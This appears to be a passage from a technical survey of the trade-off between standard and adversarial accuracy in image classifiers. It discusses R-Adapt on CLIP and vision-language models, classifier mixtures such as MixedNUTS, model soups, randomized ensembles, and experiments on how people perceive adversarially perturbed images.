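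Nie and colleagues imitated both effects without changing CLIP's weights. Their method, R-Adapt, blurs the image slightly and blends a fixed set of numbers, the anchor, into the output of the first attention block. The simplest version takes the anchor from CLIP's response to a white image and needs no training. Another takes it from FARE, and a third, R-Adapt+, trains only the anchor, using attacked versions of 2,000 ImageNet images. The table gives averages over the 16 datasets, with an attack radius of 4/255. APGD-CE is the part of AutoAttack that runs a self-adjusting PGD on cross-entropy.

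| Model | Standard | PGD | APGD-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| TGA | 56.3% | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, no training | 66.2% | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5% | 53.8% | 55.6% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 53.5% | 57.2% |

R-Adapt+ loses 2.8 points of standard accuracy, compared with 13.6 for FARE. Nie and colleagues emphasise its 4.4-point lead over FARE under APGD-CE, but under plain PGD it is 0.2 points behind. A cautious reading is that the two are about equally robust and that FARE's extra loss of almost 11 points of standard accuracy brings no benefit. On ImageNet itself, R-Adapt+ has 66.9% standard accuracy and 64.0% under APGD-CE.

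More training data made little difference to CLIP's robustness. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 images raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points on Caltech256 and lowered it by more than 2 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 results, because CLIP had already learned from an enormous dataset and the method adjusts very few parameters.

The robust accuracies are probably too high. APGD-CE should normally find at least as many errors as plain PGD. Against FARE it does, but against the training-free version of R-Adapt it leaves accuracy 9 points higher than PGD does. This suggests that the attacks miss some harmful changes. FARE's accuracy under PGD also falls by less than a point when the radius grows from 1/255 to 4/255, which is surprisingly little. Another attack, FAB, left the undefended CLIP with 27.7% accuracy at both 2/255 and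 4/255, although PGD reduced it to zero.

Nie and colleagues also report the attacks in AutoAttack separately. The full test's score would be no higher than the lowest separate score and could be well below it. An attack designed around the blur and the anchor might lower the score further, because blurring still lets an attacker make broad, smooth changes. The claim that R-Adapt+ matches FARE's robustness depends on the attacks, but the finding about standard accuracy doesn't.

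Some loss of standard accuracy remains, and its size varies by dataset. In a test of R-Adapt's parts, the blur and the anchor together lowered standard accuracy from 88.1% to 86.9% on Caltech256, but from 54.8% to 46.2% on EuroSAT and from 90.8% to 80.6% on Food101, a set of photographs of dishes. On Food101, the blur alone lowered accuracy by 5 points and the anchor alone by 6.7. Recognising a dish may depend on fine texture, which the blur and the anchor suppress.

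Nie and colleagues also applied R-Adapt+ to LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, models that answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. They used 300 photographs and an attack with a radius of 16/255, designed to make the model mistake one object for another. They counted an answer as correct if it identified the original object.

| Model and anchor training | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
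|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no defence | 100.0% | 21.3% | 100.0% | 22.6% |
| LLaVA, trained at 4/255 | 100.0% | 38.7% | 100.0% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA, trained at 16/255 | 99.3% | 85.3% | 98.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, no defence | 100.0% | 28.7% | 100.0% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, trained at 4/255 | 100.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, trained at 16/255 | 100.0% | 75.3% | 98.3% | 72.4% |

The defended models lose at most 1.7 points on unaltered pictures, but they only had to name an object that the undefended models always recognise. A test this easy would not reveal the kind of loss that appears on Food101. The undefended models still answered correctly in more than a fifth of cases when attacked at a very large radius, so a stronger attack would probably lower the defended models' scores too.

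## Combining a standard and a robust classifier

Some RobustBench entries combine a standard network with a robust one. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) averaged the probabilities that the two networks assign to each class. The robust network usually determines the answer under attack, and the standard one can correct some of its mistakes on unaltered images.

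### The mixture and its guarantee

Let gᵢ(x) be the probability that the standard model gives to class i, and hᵢ(x) the probability from the robust model. The mixture predicts the class with the largest value of

mᵢ(x) = (1 − α) · gᵢ(x) + α · hᵢ(x)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the robust model. Changing it requires no training, whereas changing the weight in TRADES means training a new network.

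The mixture can be robust even if an attacker controls the standard model's output completely. Call the robust model's lead of its top class over the runner-up its margin. Suppose the robust model predicts class y with a margin of at least (1 − α)/α under every allowed change. Then for any altered input and any other class i,

m_y − mᵢ = (1 − α)(g_y − gᵢ) + α(h_y − hᵢ) ≥ −(1 − α) + α · (1 − α)/α = 0

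The first term can't be lower than −(1 − α), because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The mixture therefore keeps predicting y, except possibly in an exact tie. A margin can't exceed 1, so the guarantee requires α to be at least ½. It also requires averaging probabilities rather than logits, the unbounded scores from which a network calculates its probabilities. If logits were averaged, an attacker could outweigh the robust model by making the standard model's logits very large.

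With α = 0.8, the required margin is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The table shows two pictures of a cat, with the probabilities for "cat" and "dog" only.

| Picture | Standard model | Robust model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | cat 0.00, dog 1.00 | cat 0.60, dog 0.30 | cat 0.48, dog 0.44 |
| Unaltered | cat 0.98, dog 0.01 | cat 0.35, dog 0.45 | cat 0.48, dog 0.36 |

In the first row, the attack has fooled the standard model completely, but the robust model's margin of 0.30 is large enough to keep the mixture's answer right. In the second row, the robust model is wrong by a margin of only 0.10, and the standard model corrects the error. If the robust model had instead favoured "dog" by 0.60 to 0.30, the mixture would have been wrong too.

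If the robust model has a certificate, the mixture can have one too, as Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) show in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*. Suppose the robust model has weight α in the mixture, and its top probability on the unaltered input exceeds the next highest by M. Suppose also that changing the input by a distance t changes each of its probabilities by at most Lt. The robust model then keeps its answer within a radius of M/(2L), and the mixture gives the same answer within a radius of (M − (1 − α)/α)/(2L). For M = 0.75 and α = 0.8, the mixture's certified radius is two-thirds of the robust model's.

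### Why the robust model's confidence matters

The same threshold, (1 − α)/α, decides which right answers survive an attack and which wrong answers the standard model can correct. Mixing therefore helps only if the robust model has larger margins when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on unaltered images. Bai and colleagues measured the average margins of two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10:

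| Model | Right, unaltered | Wrong, unaltered | Right, AutoAttack | Wrong, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.982 | 0.698 | none right | 0.986 |
| Robust | 0.854 | 0.434 | 0.774 | 0.553 |

The robust model's median margin was 0.933 for right answers under attack but only 0.378 for wrong answers on unaltered images. At α = 0.8, the standard model can therefore correct fewer than half of those mistakes, however confident it is. Lowering α to about 0.73 lets the standard model override margins up to 0.378, so it can correct up to half of the mistakes while most of the right answers stay protected.

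Mixing doesn't help when the robust model's margin is the same for right and wrong answers. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that uses only the strong feature should always give its chosen label a probability of 95%, so its margin is always 0.90. Suppose the classifier that averages the weak features always gives its chosen label a probability of 100%. The mixture then always gives the same answers as one of the two classifiers, the strong-feature one when α is above 0.526 and the averaging one when α is smaller.

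Certified models can also have margins unsuitable for mixing. Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the input. Bai and colleagues compared a mixture containing a smoothed classifier with a plain smoothed classifier of equal standard accuracy. Under the general bound given above, the mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. Under a tighter bound specific to smoothed classifiers, the plain one did better. The researchers suggest that smoothed classifiers mix poorly because they are often right under attack but with low confidence.

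### A separate weight for each image

A fixed α is a compromise, because the best weight depends on the input. The standard model is better on unaltered images, and the robust model is usually better on attacked ones. An attack that targets only the robust model is an exception, because it barely affects the standard model. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, attacks on mixtures with α above 0.9967 left the standard model more accurate than the robust one.

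Bai and colleagues prove that some function α(x) makes the mixture right whenever either model is right. They assume that no altered image lies within ε of images from two different classes. Their function sets α to 0 where the standard model is right and to 1 elsewhere, so computing it requires the correct label. If the same assumption holds for the whole distribution, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier already exists, as Yang and colleagues showed for separated data. The theorem therefore adds little evidence that a real system can avoid the trade-off.

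In practice, a third network estimates α. This mixing network resembles a detector of attacked images. It takes intermediate features from both base models, processes them with a modified ResNet-18 and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on unaltered and attacked images without changing the base models.

The training loss rewards the mixture for correct answers and the mixing network for identifying which base model to prefer. Rewarding only correct answers would have given the mixing network too little to learn from, because one robust network rarely failed on the training images. It classified 93.01% of attacked training images correctly, but only 45.55% of attacked test images.

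The mixing network gives an attacker another target, since lowering α gives more weight to the vulnerable standard model. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had earlier defeated a similar detector by attacking it and the classifier together. Bai and colleagues therefore tested four attacks on CIFAR-100. The first used PGD without the mixing network's gradient, and the second used PGD with the gradient of the whole system. The third used AutoAttack on the whole system, and the fourth added a component designed to lower α.

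| Attacks used to train the mixing network | Standard | PGD, partial gradient | PGD, full gradient | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, also lowering α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, partial gradient | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| PGD, full gradient | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| PGD attacks from AutoAttack | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

The robust base model has 69.17% standard accuracy, 40.86% accuracy under PGD and 36.98% under AutoAttack. The first mixture gained almost 15 points of standard accuracy. It lost practically no robust accuracy under the weakest attack, but more than 13 points under AutoAttack. The third mixture had a much better trade-off, gaining 11.7 points of standard accuracy and losing 4.2 points of robust accuracy under the strongest attack.

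These tests don't rule out a different attack that fools the mixing network more often. A minimum value for α would limit the effect of such an attack, because the guarantee would then hold wherever the robust model's margin is large enough for that minimum.

### MixedNUTS

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mixing network with a formula that increases the difference between large and small margins. The standard model's chosen class receives a probability of 1, and all other classes receive 0. The mixture then picks that class exactly when the robust model's highest class probability exceeds its probability for that class by less than (1 − α)/α.

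For each image, the method first rescales the robust model's logits to have mean 0 and variance 1. It then changes each rescaled logit z as follows and converts the results back into probabilities:

u = GELU(z + c)

new logit = s · |u|ᵖ · sign(u)

GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones towards zero. The power p then enlarges the differences among the high scores. On CIFAR-100, the chosen values are s = 0.612, c = −2.14, p = 3.57 and α = 0.986, which set the threshold at 0.014. If the top two rescaled logits are 6 and 3 and the rest are spread around zero, the formula raises the margin from about 0.7 to almost 1. If the top two are instead 3 and 2.8, it reduces the margin from about 0.02 to about 0.001, which is below the threshold, so the standard model can determine the answer.

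The formula rarely changes the robust model's top class, so the benefit comes from that model's margins. To set s, p, c and α, the researchers tried 512 combinations of the first three on 1,000 images. For each combination, they calculated the α that would keep a chosen share of the correct answers under attack above the threshold (98.5% on CIFAR and 99% on ImageNet). They then picked the combination that left the fewest wrong answers above the threshold. The values worked about as well on other images.

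The next table compares the results with those of both base models. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, adapted to the mixture where necessary. The standard models have 0% robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard model, standard | Robust model, standard | MixedNUTS, standard | Robust model, robust | MixedNUTS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 93.27% | 95.19% | 71.07% | 69.71% |
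| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% | 75.22% | 83.08% | 42.67% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% | 78.92% | 81.48% | 59.56% | 58.50% |

The largest gain is on CIFAR-100, where standard accuracy rose by 7.9 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.9. With the same two base models, adaptive smoothing (the method with the mixing network) reached 85.21% standard accuracy and 38.72% robust accuracy, which is more accurate but less robust. On CIFAR-10, with a slightly different robust model, it reached 95.23% and 68.06%. The adaptive smoothing paper reports no ImageNet result.

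In an ablation on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, the MixedNUTS formula raised standard accuracy from 77.6% with plain mixing to 82.8%, and robust accuracy from 39.9% to 41.6%. All three MixedNUTS mixtures are still 3 to 8 points less accurate than their standard base models.

### Attacking the whole mixture

MixedNUTS is harder to test than an ordinary network. It replaces the standard model's probabilities with a single 1 for the chosen class, and small changes to an image usually leave that class the same, so this step removes the gradient that PGD needs. The formula can also flatten the robust model's gradient. Bai and colleagues therefore calculated gradients for a similar mixture that kept the standard model's ordinary probabilities and relied mostly on the robust model's untransformed ones. They then checked whether the resulting images fooled the real mixture.

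When the attack did not bypass the formula, the CIFAR-100 mixture seemed to have 42.97% robust accuracy instead of 41.80%. The higher figure exceeds the robust base model's 42.67%, so the weaker test would have hidden the trade-off. Square Attack exposed the problem by finding 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed. After the correction, it found no such images. A second way of restoring the gradients gave 41.91%, close to the reported 41.80%.

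### What a successful mixture shows

A mixture assigns a label to every image, so it is a classifier, and any limit that holds for all classifiers holds for it. On the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, a mixture with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, however α is set. A mixture can still show that single networks fell short of the best attainable combinations of standard and robust accuracy.

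In the MixedNUTS results, each mixture is more accurate but less robust than its robust base model, so neither is better on both measures. The standard base models were also trained on large additional image collections, which may account for some of the gain in standard accuracy.

A comparison with TRADES avoids that problem. Bai and colleagues mixed two WRN-34-10 networks, one trained in the ordinary way and one with a TRADES weight of 6. At a suitable fixed α, the mixture had about 92.5% standard accuracy and 50% accuracy under PGD. Zhang and colleagues trained a single network of the same architecture with a weight of 1, and it had 88.64% standard accuracy and 49.14% under PGD. Unless PGD overstates the mixture's robustness, the single network's lower standard accuracy was therefore not necessary for its robustness. Bai and colleagues also ran tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a version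 of AutoAttack adapted to mixtures, and mixtures again did better than TRADES networks with intermediate weights.

The mixture's advantage might come from its size, since it uses two networks. A TRADES network enlarged to as many parameters as MixedNUTS did no better than the original, though the researchers suspect that its training schedule didn't suit its size. A better training method can also close the gap. Instance adaptive adversarial training, which varies the attack radius between training images, produced a single WRN-34-10 with 89.19% standard and 53.73% PGD accuracy, which is on the mixture's curve. Both results suggest that part of the loss in TRADES comes from the training method rather than the photographs.

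On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS also lowers the upper limit on any unavoidable loss of standard accuracy to 4.8 points, from 6.3 for the leading single network. However, its robust accuracy is lower, at 69.7% compared with 73.7%.

### Averaging the networks' weights

A mixture has to run both networks on every image. Averaging their parameters instead produces one ordinary network, called a model soup. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, combined robust and standard networks this way:

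soup parameters = w · robust parameters + (1 − w) · standard parameters

The parameters of two separately trained networks generally don't correspond, so averaging them would not work. Croce and colleagues therefore started with one robust network and fine-tuned a copy of it on unaltered images. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, one to three passes through the data were enough, and even a third of a pass sufficed. Changing w shifted the soup smoothly between higher standard accuracy and higher robust accuracy.

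This gives an operator control over the balance, but it doesn't show that soups are better than single networks trained for the same balance. When Croce and colleagues combined networks robust to ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, their best soup had 42.0% accuracy against all three kinds together, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on all three.

Soups can still show that ordinary adversarial training does not always find the most robust parameters available, even for the attack it uses. On CIFAR-10, a soup made of 90% of an ℓ∞-robust network and 10% of a copy fine-tuned against ℓ2 attacks resisted ℓ∞ attacks better than the original network did. On ImageNet, the best value of w, the original network's weight in the soup, was above 1, which moves the parameters away from the fine-tuned copy.

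### Choosing a classifier at random

Another approach is to pick one of several classifiers at random for each input. Suppose one change to an image fools the first classifier and another change fools the second, but no single change fools both. An attacker can always fool either classifier on this image if it is used alone, but if a coin flip selects the classifier after the attacker has chosen a change, the answer is right at least half the time.

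Choosing between classifiers at random can also reduce robustness. If an attacker can fool only the first of two classifiers, a coin flip between them is right half the time, while the second alone would always be right. Random choice is therefore a poor way to combine a standard and a robust model. An attacker can fool the standard model on practically every image, so a coin flip has at most about 50% robust accuracy, even if the robust model is perfect.

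Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, use game theory to argue for choosing between classifiers at random. They treat classification as a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to alter the inputs. If the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side can always improve its result by switching. They also state that, for any given deterministic classifier, some random mixture has a better worst-case guarantee.

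Pinot and colleagues' argument depends on the assumption that inputs of either class can occur anywhere. This excludes separated classes, where a deterministic classifier can already be perfect. They also describe a one-dimensional example with two normal distributions in which a fixed classifier and an attacker who faces no penalty do form a stable pair. Choosing a classifier at random can't help there, because no classifier in the mixture does better against that attack than the fixed one.

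On CIFAR-10, their random mixture had 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training. However, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) argues that adaptive PGD overstates the robustness of such systems, and finds them more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained networks. One possible weakness of PGD is that if it averages the gradients of two classifiers and these point in opposite directions, they cancel out, even when either classifier would be easy to fool separately.

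*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) is more favourable to random choice. It derives limits on what random choice can achieve and the conditions under which it helps, and proposes a training method based on these results. But random choice can't avoid a population trade-off like the one Tsipras and colleagues constructed, because their proof uses only the probability of each answer and so also covers classifiers that answer at random.

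## How people classify attacked images

No network or mixture built so far combines the best standard accuracy with the best robust accuracy, but many researchers believe people do. People recognise everyday objects reliably and hardly seem to notice the changes that fool networks. If that is right, an accurate and robust classifier already exists, and the trade-off can't be a property of photographs. Several groups have tested this belief by showing people attacked images.

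### The argument from human vision

The argument needs three premises:

- people classify unaltered images accurately
- people still give the right answer under every allowed change, including changes designed to fool people
- a computer could reproduce whatever the brain does with the pixels

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) argues that the brain would prove that resistance to a class of attacks is possible, but only if there were conclusive evidence that brains resist those attacks. The paper compares this to object recognition, which researchers thought they could build because brains already did it.

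Tsipras and colleagues doubt the first premise, that people are accurate, on benchmarks where networks outscore them. The second premise, that people are robust, is harder to check because attacks such as PGD follow the gradients of the network being tested, and nobody can calculate gradients for a brain. People have therefore been tested only on images designed to fool networks. Many networks would also look robust if researchers attacked them only with images made for a very different network.

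People may also miss some changes because their eyes can't detect them. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) points out that the changes in pictures like the panda are often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. The reason doesn't matter for the existence argument, because a classifier could also discard fine detail. But this protection ends once the changes become visible. A survey of 330 people in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used a radius of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, as its example of high perturbation.

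Measurements inside the brain also count against the second premise. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) developed attacks on the activity of neurons in the primate visual system. The neurons were about as susceptible as robustly trained networks.

### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues showed attacked photographs to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The attacks targeted ten networks at once, each with an added first layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. They could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

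People made more mistakes on attacked images than on unaltered ones. Lower image quality alone could have caused this, so the researchers also added each perturbation upside down, which hardly affected the networks. People still made more mistakes with the upright version than with the upside-down one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same numbers of participants and estimates the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

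In another condition, neither available answer was right. For example, participants had to call an airplane a cat or a dog. They chose the attack's target class more often than chance, so the perturbations carried some information about that class.

With unlimited time, people were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues give two possible explanations. People may resist these attacks using feedback connections in the brain, which the networks lacked. Or people may be just as vulnerable to other attacks, which researchers can't find using networks so unlike the brain. Only the first explanation supports the argument from human vision.

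Veerabadran and colleagues later removed the time limit and used radii from 2 to 16 steps. In three experiments with about 390 participants each, people saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose, for example, the more cat-like one. They agreed with the networks about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. This shows that people are sensitive to small perturbations, but not that they misclassify the pictures. A person can find one version of a truck picture slightly more cat-like than the other and still call both trucks.

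### Attacks made with robust networks

Much larger effects appeared when researchers used robust networks to design the changes. For *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no noise pattern afterwards, and participants chose one of nine animal classes.

At an ℓ2 radius of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. The result changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief exposure doesn't explain it.

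A radius of 30 is small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130, but large for a robustness test. Changing each of the 150,528 colour values in these pictures by 4/255, the usual ImageNet limit, gives a Euclidean length of only about 6. The experiment therefore shows that people aren't robust to changes about five times that length, but it doesn't show whether they are robust at the usual limit. Producing the same effect also took a change roughly twice as large in people as in a comparable robust network.

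Gaziv and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds on human sensitivity, because their networks only approximate human vision. *L-WISE* (2024) used the same technique to raise human accuracy by perturbing images towards the correct class, and larger perturbations raised it further.

### The human test on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on images attacked at the benchmark radius, 8/255. They collected the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a vision-language model, also labelled the attacked images.

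The people's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get the other 7,371 attacked images right:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

Here 1,675 is the average number of the 2,629 attacked images that a person labelled correctly, or about 64%. GPT-4 managed only 44%.

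The scaling-law study concludes that human accuracy levels off near 90%, close to the plateau in its scaling law. But its participants saw attacks against only one network, and one measurement can't show levelling off. Judging by the results of Gaziv and colleagues, people would probably have classified attacks on an ordinary network about as accurately as unaltered images. Attacks on a future, more robust network might reduce their accuracy below the level measured.

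The estimate also includes ordinary mistakes. If accuracy on the attacked images was 64%, a drop of 25% implies that people got 11% to 15% of the unaltered versions wrong, depending on whether the drop is in percentage points or relative. They would have made roughly a third of their errors without any attack. On the other hand, the estimate may be too high, because people might fail on some of the 7,371 images and because nobody designed the attacks to fool people.

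### Images whose label no longer fits

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if it no longer shows a recognisable object of its original class. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. One picture labelled "horse", for example, looked like a dog after the attack. The other invalid images were ambiguous.

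If invalid images count as failures of the test, 7.3 of the network's 26.3 percentage points of robust error should not count against it. Excluding those images raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%.

This correction favours the network because the researchers looked for invalid images only among those it got wrong, so removing an image could only raise its score. Their rule also ignores people's answers for the unaltered versions, so a picture that was too blurry to recognise before the attack could count as invalid. The count of 727 is a rough estimate because it relies on three people from one research team.

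Invalid images could also affect training. In one example, the weaker attack used in training altered an image of a horse so that people might see either a horse or a dog, but the image kept the label "horse". If this happens often, adversarial training includes many misleading labels, which could lower standard accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images from training but treat this finding as preliminary.

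### Robust networks that ignore real changes

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite kind of mistake, looking for small changes that alter what a picture shows but not how a robust network classifies it. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but networks that are too insensitive to changes still classify it as a 3.

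The automated method takes a digit, finds the closest training digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and moves the original towards it within the allowed radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| ℓ∞ radius | Automated changes that succeeded | Hand-made changes that succeeded |
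|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network was certified to have at least 87% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.4. On the automated examples at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, its agreement with people fell to 12%. The certificate is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even where people see a different digit.

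Undefended networks did better on these examples than adversarially trained ones. At a radius of 0.3, an undefended network's labels matched people's on 33% of the successful changes, while the labels of a network adversarially trained at that radius matched on none. Agreement fell as the training radius grew, but even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

The standard test set doesn't reveal this problem because its digits are centred, upright and clean, so a network can use clues that work only in this collection. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives attacks of size 0.4 but is probably little help with other handwriting. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement with people, though not to the level of an undefended network.

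No norm measures the distance between images the way people do. In one ImageNet photograph, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier that must keep its label under every change of that size therefore has to give the goldfinch and the pineapple the same label.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) found the same fault with much larger changes to the images. A CIFAR-10 network kept its original answer on every altered test picture, while another network's accuracy on them fell to about 49%. A pilot with five people also found a gap between people and the network, and adversarial training didn't help. The changes were about 32 times the usual ℓ2 radius, so they don't affect benchmark scores.

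### What follows for robust accuracy

If some allowed changes alter an image's correct label, 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target for a classifier meant to match human vision. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) argues further that such a classifier shouldn't be robust to all small changes, because people aren't. Label-respecting definitions of error avoid the problem by excluding changes that alter the correct label.

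Contrary to what Bartoldson and colleagues conclude, a classifier can still get a perfect score by answering "horse" for every picture within 8/255 of a horse photograph, including those that now look like dogs. The certified digit network does much the same. This creates a real trade-off with standard accuracy only if a camera could also produce one of those dog-like pictures from a real dog, because the classifier would then get that photograph wrong. The measured distances between CIFAR-10 classes show no such conflict, but a sample of that size could easily miss one.

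The attacks may also have fooled people without changing the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues took the judgement of people with unlimited time as the true label, but that judgement can't establish the right answer if those people are fooled too. When the label records a real object, such as a road sign, the original label stays correct, and a network fooled by the attack is still wrong even if people make the same mistake.

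People's answers also depend on how researchers ask for them. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance after researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options. That finding concerns adversarial images in general and doesn't explain the 60% success rate of Gaziv and colleagues' targeted attacks.

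*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) suggests that robust networks still classify images differently from people. The study generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and 60 people chose between two classes for each image. On images designed to divide other networks, all four robust networks predicted people's answers better than chance but worse than the other participants' majority answer did. The same was true of 17 more networks from RobustBench. Attacks on today's robust networks are therefore an imperfect way to find human mistakes, and people's true robust accuracy at 8/255 remains unknown.
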